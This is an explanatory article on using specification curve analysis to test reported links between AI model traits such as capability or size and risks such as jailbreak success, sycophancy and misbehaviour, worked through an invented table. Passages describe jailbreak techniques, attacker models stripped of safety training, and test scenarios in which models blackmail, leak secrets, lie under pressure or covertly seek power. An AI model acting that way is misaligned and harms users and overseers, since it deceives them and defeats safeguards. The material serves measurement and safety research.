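# Testing the reported correlates of AI model risk with specification curve analysis

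## What a correlate of model risk is, and why the choice of analysis matters

Specification curve analysis is a statistical method that tests whether a research result depends on how the researchers analysed their data. The analyst runs every defensible version of the analysis and examines the results together. The results at issue here come from studies that compare many AI models and report that some trait, such as size or capability, is associated with more or less bad behaviour. Such a trait is called a correlate of risk. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily AI models take unsafe actions, looked at one possible correlate. It compared each model's safety score with its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, and found almost no relation.

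The word "model" has two meanings in this subject. To an AI researcher it is a trained system such as Claude or GPT-4o, while to a statistician it is an equation that describes data. Below, "AI model" always means the trained system, and the statistician's equation goes by its own name, usually "regression". An AI model may also exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI), allows for this in its glossary but uses "model" to mean a single version in comparisons. A study of correlates also needs to treat each version as a separate model.

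A model family is a group of AI models that share a developer and a line of descent, such as the sizes or successive versions of one series. For example, *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, includes a comparison within a family, between Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and Claude-Opus-4.8.

### The table behind the claim

Studies of correlates start from a table with one row per AI model. The one below is invented.

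| AI model | Released | Reasoning | Parameters (billions) | Capability (% correct) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | 2023 | no | 8 | 40 | 52 |
| Plover Small | 2024 | no | 7 | 50 | 30 |
| Heron 2 | 2024 | no | 30 | 60 | 44 |
| Plover Large | 2025 | no | 70 | 70 | 26 |
| Wren | 2025 | no | undisclosed | 80 | 34 |
| Heron 3 | 2026 | yes | undisclosed | 90 | 18 |

The last column is the risk and the others are traits. Capability is the share of questions that an AI model gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. An AI model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Some studies use training compute instead, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. "Reasoning" marks AI models that write out long working before they answer. Two parameter counts are missing because developers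 of closed AI models often keep them secret, so an analyst who picks size as the trait loses a third of the rows.

Real tables look similar. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 AI models with their scores on three safety benchmarks and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Llama-3.1-8B scores only 30.4% on GPQA, but it has the best score of all 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI model carries out harmful tasks. It also has the worst score on one R-Judge measure, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless.

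### Jailbreaks, sycophancy and misbehaviour

A jailbreak is an attempt to make an AI model comply with a harmful request by changing the request or the AI model's settings. The attacker might add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or write the request in code. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which such an attack obtains a harmful answer, under stated rules for attempts and scoring. The judge decides which answers count as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge may be a person, a search for certain strings of text, or another AI model. They treat the observed rate as an estimate and call the exact quantity it estimates the estimand.

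Jailbreak success depends a good deal on how many attempts the rules allow. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, jailbreak success also depends on the evaluator, the defences and the assumptions about the attacker.

The same survey defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure it with multiple-choice questions. In one, a user calls it "bold and smart" to put an entire life's savings into high-risk investments. Three of the four answers urge some caution and the fourth congratulates the user. They ask 200 such questions 20 times each, and the sycophancy rate is the share of replies that pick the flattering answer.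 Other tests measure something different. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) separates agreement with false facts, with the user's judgements, and with the user's feelings. The definition in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), "caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding the truth", fits the first kind best, so an AI model could pass a test built on it and still flatter people about their feelings.

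Misbehaviour is a looser term for harmful or dishonest conduct in a test scenario. It includes deception, such as stating something under pressure that the AI model has concluded is false in its private reasoning, and power seeking, such as covertly acquiring resources that the task does not need. Wang and colleagues gave AI models 100 decisions to make in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The rate of misbehaviour is the share of such decisions in which the model misbehaves.

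### Four statistics

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend. In the invented table, the average capability is 65 and the average attack success rate is 34. Multiplying each AI model's differences from these two averages and adding up the products gives −880. The squared differences add up to 1,750 for capability and 760 for the attack success rate, so the Pearson correlation coefficient is −880 / √(1,750 × 760), or −0.76. The Spearman coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks instead of raw scores, so one extreme AI model affects it less. Here it is −0.71.

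A regression slope is the steepness of the best-fitting line. Here it is −880 / 1,750, or about −0.50, so each extra point of capability is associated with about half a point less attack success. A correlation can be strong even when the slope is shallow, because the points can lie close to a shallow line.

With only six AI models, the slope could easily have come out differently. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true slope, and if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain it. Here the range is −1.09 to +0.09, so the data are consistent with both a steep fall in risk and a very slight rise.

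The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if there were no relation. Here it is 0.08. People often misread it as the probability that the finding is wrong. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and a significant result is a false positive when no real effect exists. The interval and the p-value both assume that the rows are independent, which is doubtful because three of the six are Herons.

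### Why anyone wants a correlate

One reason is that a developer would like to know how an AI model will behave before anyone has trained it. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark around this problem. They set aside the five most capable of 17 AI models and used results on the other 12 to try to predict which kinds of training data would make those five misbehave.

Another is deciding which AI models to examine closely, since thorough testing costs money. The EU's AI Act already uses a trait for this, the amount of computation used in training. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and such AI models fall under stricter rules. Under Recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors"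 of capabilities and the risk that comes with them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also waives outside evaluation for an AI model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference AI model. One of the three conditions for that status is that the AI model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks.

How well this works depends on how strongly the trait correlates with risk. The chairs who drafted the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned, in a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's edition, that the compute threshold may soon cover more than just the most advanced AI models. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) proposes reserving the most expensive safety tests for AI models that pass a capability threshold or go into high-risk uses. Vanschoren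 also cautions that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that an AI model below the frontier can still have dangerous tendencies. If the correlation is weak, some of those models would skip the most expensive tests.

People also use correlates to learn whether models will become safer as they become more capable. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collects the reported trends with model size and finds that they differ in direction from risk to risk, so a general answer looks unlikely.

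That last use needs more than a correlation. A forecast can rest on any pattern that continues into the next AI model, whatever produces it, but making AI models safer by making them more capable works only if capability is the cause. In the invented table, the more capable AI models are also newer. Perhaps developers spent more on safety training each year, in which case attack success would fall as capability rose even if capability had no effect. Safety training can also influence capability. Canale recounts that training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, on human feedback lowered its scores on some public language tests. Analysts try to deal with such alternative explanations by adjusting for other factors, for example by comparing only AI models of similar age. This works only for factors that somebody has measured, and it can hardly work at all in a table of six rows where age and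 capability rise together.

A correlation near zero does not rule out a real effect either. *PropensityBench* concludes from a coefficient of about 0.10 that making AI models smarter does not in itself make them safer. That may well be right, but some other factor with an opposite effect could also be masking a real effect of capability.

### From the table to the headline

An analyst who starts from such a table has to make a series of analytic choices before reporting any number. An analytic choice is a point at which more than one option is defensible.

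| Analytic choice | Options an analyst could defend |
|---|---|
| AI models | all available; one per family; only those with enough valid answers |
| Trait | benchmark score; parameter count; training compute; release date |
| Scale of the trait | raw value; logarithm; rank |
| Risk | which behaviour, and which benchmark for it |
| Attempts | one try per request; best of several |
| Judge | person; text search; AI model |
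| Invalid answers | leave out; count as safe; count as harmful |
| Adjustment | none; release date; developer; a second trait |
| Statistic | Pearson; Spearman; regression slope |

One complete set of answers is a specification. Nine choices with just two options apiece already give 2⁹, or 512, specifications for one table.

Some of these choices change the question, and others change only how accurately the study answers it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) puts the rules for attempts and for combining them in the first group, and the accuracy of the judge in the second. The choice of benchmark can do both. Benchmarks with the same safety label produce less similar rankings of AI models than capability benchmarks with a common label do, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026).

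Different analyses can give very different correlations. Across 20 AI models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and R-Judge when they scored R-Judge by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmful and harmless records. When they counted only the harmless records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 across their first nine AI models. Their data also included many invalid answers. On one benchmark, the share of usable output ranged from 38.7% for one AI model to 100% for others, so they had to calculate the scores two more times, once counting every unusable answer as safe and once counting every one as a successful attack.

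The same thing happens with the invented table. Suppose a fifth of Plover Small's answers were unreadable. Two analysts could then get different results without either doing anything improper. The first drops Plover Small, because Wang and colleagues excluded an AI model from R-Judge for about the same share of unreadable answers, and gets a correlation of −0.91 with a p-value of 0.03, a publishable result. The second keeps Plover Small but drops Heron 3, the only reasoning AI model, because it works differently from the rest, and gets a correlation of −0.59 with a p-value of 0.29.

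### Researcher degrees of freedom and the garden of forking paths

A reader of either analyst's paper would see one correlation and one p-value. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called this freedom to choose among analyses "researcher degrees of freedom" and measured its effect on false positives. They simulated experiments in which no effect existed, 15,000 for each scenario, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant. The rate should be 5%. Being able to choose between two outcome measures or their average raised it to 9.5%, and the option of collecting more data after a first look raised it to 7.7%. Flexible use of a control variable raised it to 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. With all four together, the rate was 60.7%. Researchers studying AI models have similar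 choices. They can use a second risk score, add a few new releases to the table, adjust for release date, or leave out the reasoning models.

They also ran a real experiment in which twenty students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040), although listening to a song cannot change a person's age.

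Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a researcher who runs a single analysis can get a misleadingly small p-value. They write a test fixed in advance as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices the researcher made beforehand. They think researchers usually run T(y; φ(y)) instead, a single test whose choices depend on the data. For example, an analyst might suspect that more capable AI models are easier to jailbreak. The full table shows no trend, but one is visible among the reasoning models, and a plausible explanation is that longer working gives an attacker more to exploit. If the trend had appeared only among the other models, the analyst could have found an equally plausible explanation. Even if the analyst runs only one test, its p-value is too small because it doesn't account for the tests the analyst would have run if the data had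 been different. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is worst when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy, all of which can easily be true of a comparison of twenty AI models on one jailbreak benchmark.

A published result therefore comes from one of many analyses that the researchers could have run, as *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) observes in its review of this literature. Rerunning a study in other ways can show how much its results depend on the choice of analysis. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran one published software development study in 3,072 defensible ways. Six of them reproduced all four of the original results. In about a third, at least one result lost its significance, in another third at least one trend reversed direction, and in the remaining third at least one regression could not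 be computed.

Simmons and colleagues asked journal reviewers to require authors to show that their results do not depend on arbitrary analytic decisions. In 2020 the same three researchers published specification curve analysis, a procedure for showing this.

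## How a specification curve is built and tested

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson first set out the method in *Specification Curve* (2015), a working paper that preceded the journal version by five years. The analyst lists all the specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant, then runs every one and plots the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each estimate underneath. Finally, the analyst uses a joint test to check whether the whole curve is more extreme than chance would produce if there were no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a study of hurricanes and a study of job applications.

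### Listing the specifications

A specification belongs in the set if it tests the hypothesis, the analyst expects it to be statistically valid, and it does not duplicate another specification. For example, the set needs only one of log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1), because they amount to the same analysis. To build the set, the analyst lists the defensible options for every analytic choice between the hypothesis and the final number, forms all the combinations, and removes those that make no sense or repeat others. Competent researchers often disagree about which specifications are valid, so they may build different sets.

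A 2014 study of hurricanes shows how large a set of specifications can become. Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. They argued that people find such names less threatening and take fewer precautions. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five major choices in the analysis.

| Analytic choice | What Jung and colleagues did | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
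| Which storms to include | left out the two deadliest | leave out one or none; also leave out the most destructive storms |
| How to measure femininity | ratings from 1 to 11 | male or female |
| What to adjust for | damage in dollars; air pressure | logarithm of damage; year |
| Type of regression | negative binomial, a regression for counts | ordinary regression on the logarithm of deaths + 1 |
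| Which effect to test | whether the name matters more in more destructive storms | whether the name matters overall; whether it matters more in storms with stronger winds |

The supplement to *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) gives reasons for each option. Jung and colleagues dropped Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416 deaths) only after running the regressions with both storms included, so an analysis that keeps them is at least as defensible. The last choice, whether to look for the effect mainly in destructive storms, is harder. One reason to do so is that ignoring a harmless storm causes no deaths. But Jung and colleagues stated their hypothesis simply as feminine names leading to more deaths, and 90% of the hurricanes killed at least one person.

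The combinations came to 1,728 specifications, but the set is incomplete. Tropical storms too weak to count as hurricanes also have names, and adding them would have more than doubled the sample. Simonsohn and colleagues left them out because the data in most studies are harder to extend. They also admit that an analyst will always think of another good specification afterwards.

### Drawing and reading the curve

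The six invented AI models are enough for a small specification curve. Suppose analysts disagree only about which models to include and which correlation coefficient to use. Three options for the models and two for the coefficient give six specifications, shown here in order of their results.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation of capability with attack success** | −0.91 | −0.90 | −0.76 | −0.71 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
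| All six AI models | | | ● | ● | | |
| Without Plover Small | ● | ● | | | | |
| Without Heron 3 | | | | | ● | ● |
| Pearson | ● | | ● | | ● | |
| Spearman | | ● | | ● | | ● |

In a real figure, the row of correlations becomes the upper panel. Each estimate is a dot at the height of its value, and the dots are ordered from lowest to highest, so they form a rising curve. Many analysts colour the significant estimates differently. The panel shows how far apart the estimates are, how many fall on each side of zero, and how many are significant.

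The lower panel has a row for every option, and the marks directly below an estimate show which options produced it. If the marks in a row cluster near one end of the curve, that option tends to produce high or low estimates. If they are spread evenly, it makes little difference. Here the selection of AI models determines the order of the whole curve, while switching from Pearson to Spearman never changes the correlation by more than 0.1. Disputes about the size of this correlation should therefore focus on whether to include Plover Small and Heron 3.

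In the hurricane study, the estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more deaths for a storm with a feminine name. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were positive, as Jung and colleagues had predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. The lower panel showed that a researcher could have reported one of the 24 negative estimates only by choosing an unusual combination of options, such as ignoring the year, using the logarithm of damage and running an ordinary regression.

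A figure with 1,728 columns is unreadable, so Simonsohn and colleagues plotted the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. When there are too many specifications to run, they suggest running a random few thousand. In their supplement, they also replace the marks with smooth lines that show the share of nearby specifications using each option. About half of the specifications with the lowest estimates did not adjust for the year, compared with a fifth of those near the middle. The share was also high among the highest estimates, so ignoring the year produced extreme results in both directions.

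The curve also helped with a dispute about the hurricane study. The journal that published the study later printed four critiques, which disagreed with each other. For example, one proposed adding an extra term involving damage to the regression, and another proposed leaving damage out completely. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that readers do not have to decide who was right, because even with the original study's storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice makes the result non-significant.

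### Testing the whole curve

The 1,728 specifications all use the same storms, and many differ only in a single control variable, so their estimates are correlated. If the estimates were independent coin tosses, 1,704 positive ones would be practically impossible without a real effect. Because they are correlated, the count is weaker evidence than that. In the extreme case where all 1,728 specifications were the same regression, every estimate would have the same sign in any dataset, whether or not names had an effect.

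A fair test therefore needs to know what curves look like when there is no effect but the specifications overlap just as much. Simonsohn and colleagues obtained such curves with a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the column of names, so that each storm receives the name of a random storm. Deaths, damage, year and everything else stay where they are.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data.
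3. Reduce the resulting curve to a single number, such as its median.
4. Repeat this many times (500 in their case) and count how often the number is at least as extreme as in the real data. That share is the p-value of the joint test.

In the shuffled data, any link between names and deaths is due to chance. All the specifications run on the same shuffled table, so nearly identical specifications give nearly identical estimates, as they do in the real data. This overlap affects the real and shuffled curves alike, so researchers don't have to work out a formula for it.

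Shuffling also protects against faulty regressions. Specifications that produce too many false positives do so in the shuffled data as well, which raises the threshold the real curve has to exceed. The test's only assumption is that any storm could have received any name. This is only roughly true of hurricanes, since they were given only female names before 1979.

The working paper summarises a curve with three numbers: the median estimate, which measures the typical size of the effect; the share of estimates with the dominant sign; and the share that have the dominant sign and are also significant. The dominant sign is whichever sign most of the estimates in that dataset have, so a curve that is 80% negative is as extreme as one that is 80% positive.

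The hurricane curve did not stand out on any of these measures. The median estimate was 1.63 additional deaths (p = 0.459). The 1,704 positive estimates, which seemed like strong evidence when treated as coin tosses, had a p-value of 0.156. Of the 500 datasets with shuffled names, 425 had at least as many significant results as the 37 in the real data, so the p-value for that measure was 0.85.

### Two findings about résumés

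The other example is a 2004 field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Some résumés had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha or Jamal, and others had names such as Emily or Greg. The researchers concluded that employers called back applicants with Black names less often, and that a better résumé helped these applicants less.

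Simonsohn and colleagues used the same 90 specifications for both conclusions, combining two types of regression, three samples (men, women or everyone) and fifteen definitions of a good résumé. The definitions ranged from a count of the improvements the researchers had made to a résumé, to a prediction of how many calls it should attract. The table gives the results of the joint tests next to those for hurricanes.

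| | Feminine names and deaths | Black names and callbacks | Black names and the benefit of a better résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 1,728 | 90 | 90 |
| Median estimate | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 3.1 percentage points fewer calls (p < 0.002) | 2.0 percentage points less benefit (p = 0.030) |
| Estimates with the predicted sign | 1,704 (p = 0.156) | 90 (p = 0.125) | 79 (p = 0.13) |
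| Of these, significant | 37 (p = 0.850) | 85 (p < 0.002) | 13 (p = 0.162) |

The callback finding is robust, since both its median and its count of significant results were more extreme than in any of the 500 shuffled datasets. However, the 90 specifications are probably less varied than they sound, because how a good résumé is defined should have little influence on the overall effect of a name. Simonsohn and colleagues say the specifications suit the other finding better.

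All 90 estimates have the predicted sign, but the result is not significant (p = 0.125). Unanimity is weak evidence here because the specifications are so similar. A shuffled dataset can at most tie this result, and Simonsohn and colleagues count each tie as half, so the p-value means that all 90 estimates also agreed in sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets.

The finding about better résumés is less certain, because the median is significant but two other measures are not. The original evidence was also indirect. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a significant benefit for applicants without Black names and no significant benefit for those with them, but did not test the difference between the groups. Simonsohn and colleagues report that this difference was not significant in either of the original article's specifications.

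It is better to choose the summary measure in advance, because an analyst who sees three p-values and reports the best one reintroduces the selective reporting that a specification curve is meant to prevent. Researchers can also register the whole set of specifications before they see the data.

Instead of the share of specifications with the dominant sign, the 2020 article uses Stouffer's Z, which combines the p-values. The calculation converts each specification's p-value to a z-score with the sign of the estimate, so that a positive estimate with p = 0.05 becomes +1.96, then adds up the scores and divides by the square root of the number of specifications. If the specifications were independent, a Z beyond ±1.96 would be significant. In an example from *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to the specr software package, 24 specifications run on data with no effect produced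 a Z of −5.32. By that rule this would be overwhelming evidence of an effect, but 95% of the curves simulated without an effect had Z values between −7.02 and 6.81, and the correct p-value was 0.128.

### When nobody assigned the trait at random

Plain shuffling suits predictors that were assigned more or less at random, such as the names of hurricanes or the names on résumés. It does not suit cross-model data, which are observational because no one assigns capability or size to AI models at random. *Resampling-based methods for biologists* explains that shuffling one predictor breaks its link with the outcome and also its links with all the other predictors. If an analyst shuffled the capability scores of AI models, newer models would no longer tend to have higher scores. Adjusting for release date would then change the estimates much less than it does in the real data, so the shuffled curves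 would be a poor guide to the results that chance alone can produce.

For such data Simonsohn and colleagues use a bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the existing rows, after changing the outcome so that there is no effect. In specr the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run all the specifications on the real data. Let b be the slope that specification k gives for the trait x.
2. Remove the estimated effect from the outcome by calculating y* = y − bx for every row. The slope of y* on x in that specification is now exactly zero. Each specification has its own b and so its own y*.
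3. From a table of N rows, draw N rows at random with replacement, so that some rows appear more than once and others not at all. Use the same draw for every specification.
4. Run each specification on the drawn rows, with its own y* as the outcome.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times or more, and compare the real curve with the curves obtained this way.

In the invented table, the slope with all six AI models was −0.50, so removing the effect raises the attack success rate of Heron 1 from 52 to about 72 and that of Heron 3 from 18 to about 63. Without Plover Small, the slope is −0.64, and the rate for Heron 1 rises to about 78. Using the same drawn rows for every specification preserves the overlap between specifications, as shuffling did for the hurricanes. However, six draws from six rows contain only four different AI models on average, so the simulated curves are based on very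 little information.

*Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* applies the procedure to speeches in seven national parliaments. It uses 500 draws per test and summarizes each curve by the number of significant specifications. The median effect of a party's conservatism on how positively its members spoke was 0.04 in Denmark and −0.04 in Sweden, both with p-values of 0.01 or less. Spain had by far the largest median effect, −0.37, but its p-value was at least 0.99. The test counted significant results regardless of effect size, so large but imprecise estimates did not count.

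According to specr, the procedure works only for regressions that are linear in the outcome and for slopes in their original units. That excludes logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a single attack succeeded, and correlation coefficients like those in the small curve above. Valdenegro, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RobustiPy*, add that subtracting an effect from an outcome with fixed limits does not generally leave a valid outcome. An attack success rate, for example, cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a p-value from this test is safer as a rough guide than as an exact probability. They also consider the median more stable than counts of signs or significant results, which can jump when an estimate moves only slightly. If rows come in groups, as AI models do in families, their software can draw whole groups instead of single rows.

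Results from early development versions of specr may also need checking. Those versions ran each regression on too many rows, which made the simulated curves too narrow and the p-values too small. The current version replaces the faulty function.

### What a significant joint test means

The null hypothesis is that the effect is zero in every specification. Vesely and Andreella (2026) point out in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* that rejecting it implies only that at least one specification has a real effect. Their alternative also gives a minimum for the number of specifications with an effect and identifies which ones they are. An analyst can then choose a specification after seeing the results and still report a valid p-value for it. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* has a similar aim and corrects the p-values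 for the number of analyses, using a method less strict than the standard Bonferroni correction when the analyses overlap.

With observational data, the joint test can correctly reject its null hypothesis and still mislead. Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, simulated data in which a treatment had no effect on the outcome once a control variable was in the regression. They used two specifications. The estimate was near 0 with the control variable and near 1 without it, so the median was about 0.5, and the joint test was significant in every simulation.

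The same could happen with AI models if newer ones resist jailbreaks better only because of their safety training. In specifications that leave out the release date, the improvement would appear to come from capability. If these specifications made up half of the set, the joint test would, given enough data, wrongly find an effect of capability. Semken and Rossell had 1,000 rows in each simulation. A table of twenty AI models would produce this false positive less often, but only because it has little power to detect any effect, and the median would be just as biased.

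A median near zero can also be misleading. Semken and Rossell reanalysed survey data on American teenagers that earlier researchers had studied with a specification curve. They found that watching television was associated with fewer thoughts of suicide, while using electronic devices was associated with more. Pooling the two made the association almost disappear. A curve that pools jailbreaking with sycophancy could hide opposite trends in the same way. To avoid this, Semken and Rossell estimate each pair of treatment and outcome separately and give more weight to the regressions that fit the data better.

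### Forerunners and relatives

Economists were running regressions in bulk long before 2015. In 1983 Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis, which tries every possible combination of control variables and accepts a relationship as robust only if it is significant in all of them. This rule is so strict that even the callback finding, with 85 significant results out of 90, would fail it. Xavier Sala-i-Martin relaxed it in his 1997 article "I just ran two million regressions", requiring only that a weighted average of the test statistics be significant. Both approaches vary only the control variables, whereas a specification curve covers every analytic choice. Simonsohn and colleagues consider this difference important because adding a control variable often changes the question, while changing the definition of an outlier usually does not.

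Epidemiologists use the term "vibration of effects" when an estimate shifts with the choice of analysis. *Visualizing vastness* treats this term, "specification curve analysis" and "multiverse analysis" as names for the same approach.

Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They start one stage earlier, with the processing of raw data. Decisions about what to exclude and how to code the rest turn the same raw data into many different datasets, each of which can give a different result. They propose running the analysis on all of them, and demonstrate this with a study of how fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes.

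Researchers now often use "multiverse analysis" for all these methods, including specification curves, but they disagree about what the results are for. *IPMAN* (2026) notes that Simonsohn and colleagues want a joint conclusion from all the specifications, which seems to conflict with Steegen and colleagues' purpose. By its account, most scholars prefer to use a multiverse to find which choices change the result, and object to reading it as an estimate of the effect. Looking for influential choices is probably the wiser use for a table of a dozen AI models, since the lower panel can show a decisive choice even when there are too few rows for a dependable joint test.

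## Which correlates have been reported, and on what evidence

A specification curve tests an existing claim. The claims about AI models relate jailbreaking, sycophancy and misbehaviour such as lying under pressure to traits of the model, usually its capability, size, training compute or reasoning. Some researchers report how often a model fails and others how often it behaves safely, so the same finding can appear as a negative correlation in one study and a positive one in another.

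### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) computed correlations for a wide range of safety benchmarks to find out how many of them mainly measure capability. A developer can raise the score on such a benchmark by training a larger AI model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The main analysis covers 26 chat models with downloadable weights from eight developers. Eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

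They gave each AI model a single capability score in four steps:

1. They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense, in a table B with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark.
2. They rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 columns that varies most from one AI model to the next. The weights form a vector called PC₁.
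4. The capability score of AI model i is its own weighted sum, (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

One number can replace the twelve benchmark scores because AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. It captures 70.8% of the variance in the table. Capability scores run from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. They are relative, so adding or removing AI models would change them. Capability in this sense is distinct from size. Llama-3 8B scores 1.10, higher than the 0.76 of Qwen-1.5 72B, which has nine times as many parameters.

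Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the results of each safety test. They expressed all the results so that higher means safer, for example by converting an attack success rate into the share of attacks that failed. They repeated the calculation with training compute for the 21 AI models whose compute they could find or estimate. The table keeps their signs, so a negative correlation means that more capable AI models are less safe.

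| Test | Correlation of safety with capability | Correlation of safety with compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI (trick questions about what a sentence implies) | +0.82 | +0.86 |
| AdvGLUE (language questions with altered wording) | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| AdvGLUE++ (the same with stronger alterations) | +0.46 | +0.49 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Jailbreaks written by an AI model (TAP) | −0.43 | −0.23 |
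| Jailbreaks found by optimization (GCG) | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| MACHIAVELLI (harmful conduct in text adventure games) | −0.50 | −0.32 |

The first three tests are static, with questions that have correct answers and wording that fooled older AI models. A more capable AI model gets them right for much the same reason that it gets any other question right. Ren and colleagues checked this with the unaltered questions behind AdvGLUE. Scores on these questions correlate with capability at 0.62, so the hostile wording made little difference. The high correlation that Wang and colleagues found between MMLU and R-Judge probably has the same explanation, since R-Judge also asks for a correct judgement.

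An AI model passes a jailbreak test by declining the request, not by working out a correct answer, and understanding the request better also makes the model better at carrying it out. Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish moral knowledge from moral behaviour. ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday ethical norms, has a correlation of +0.82 with capability, while MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy tests, which test what the model does, have negative correlations. They add that nobody should trust such a distinction without measuring.

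Their own results on image classifiers support that caution. Classifiers don't refuse requests, yet they show the same split, with a correlation of +0.98 for naturally confusing photographs and −0.42 for images that an attacker has computed to mislead them. The negative correlation comes from 63 classifiers whose developers had trained them to resist attack to different degrees. Such training usually reduces ordinary accuracy, which could by itself make the correlation negative. The language jailbreaks also weren't fully adaptive, because Ren and colleagues used attacks that others had developed on different AI models.

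Safety scores for sycophancy correlate with capability at −0.67, so sycophancy itself correlates at +0.67, and Ren and colleagues report that more capable models are more sycophantic. The correlation for safety scores is nearly the same (−0.66) in base models, which have had no chat training. Ren and colleagues list sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI under "low correlations" because they are looking for benchmarks that improve automatically as capability grows. A benchmark whose scores get worse with capability can't be used for safetywashing, but the trait it measures is still a strong correlate of risk.

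If the 26 AI models count as independent observations, the p-value is below 0.001 for the sycophancy result, about 0.03 for the TAP jailbreak result, and above 0.1 for the other two jailbreak results. From here on, a positive correlation means the risk rises with the trait.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

A year later, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that jailbreaks succeed less often against more capable AI models. They removed the safety training from 22 AI models and used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. For each target, they recorded the highest success rate that any attacker reached on 50 harmful requests with any of four attack methods. This rate falls as the target's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rises. Their fitted curve explains 83% of the variance, but only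 after they exclude four early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than their capability would suggest.

They describe this as consistent with the negative correlation that Ren and colleagues report in *Safetywashing*, but the two results point in opposite directions. *Safetywashing* measures the share of attacks that failed, so its negative correlation means that attacks succeed more often against more capable AI models. This includes attacks with TAP, which both teams used.

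Several differences could explain the disagreement. All four omitted Llama models are among the 26 in *Safetywashing*. The 29 targets also include closed AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some of them more capable than every attacker. And Panfilov and colleagues' attackers could adjust to a target's replies, which a ready-made attack cannot do. Nobody seems to have varied these differences one at a time.

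Panfilov and colleagues think that what matters is the gap in capability between attacker and target. They put both MMLU-Pro scores on a logit scale, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and define the gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

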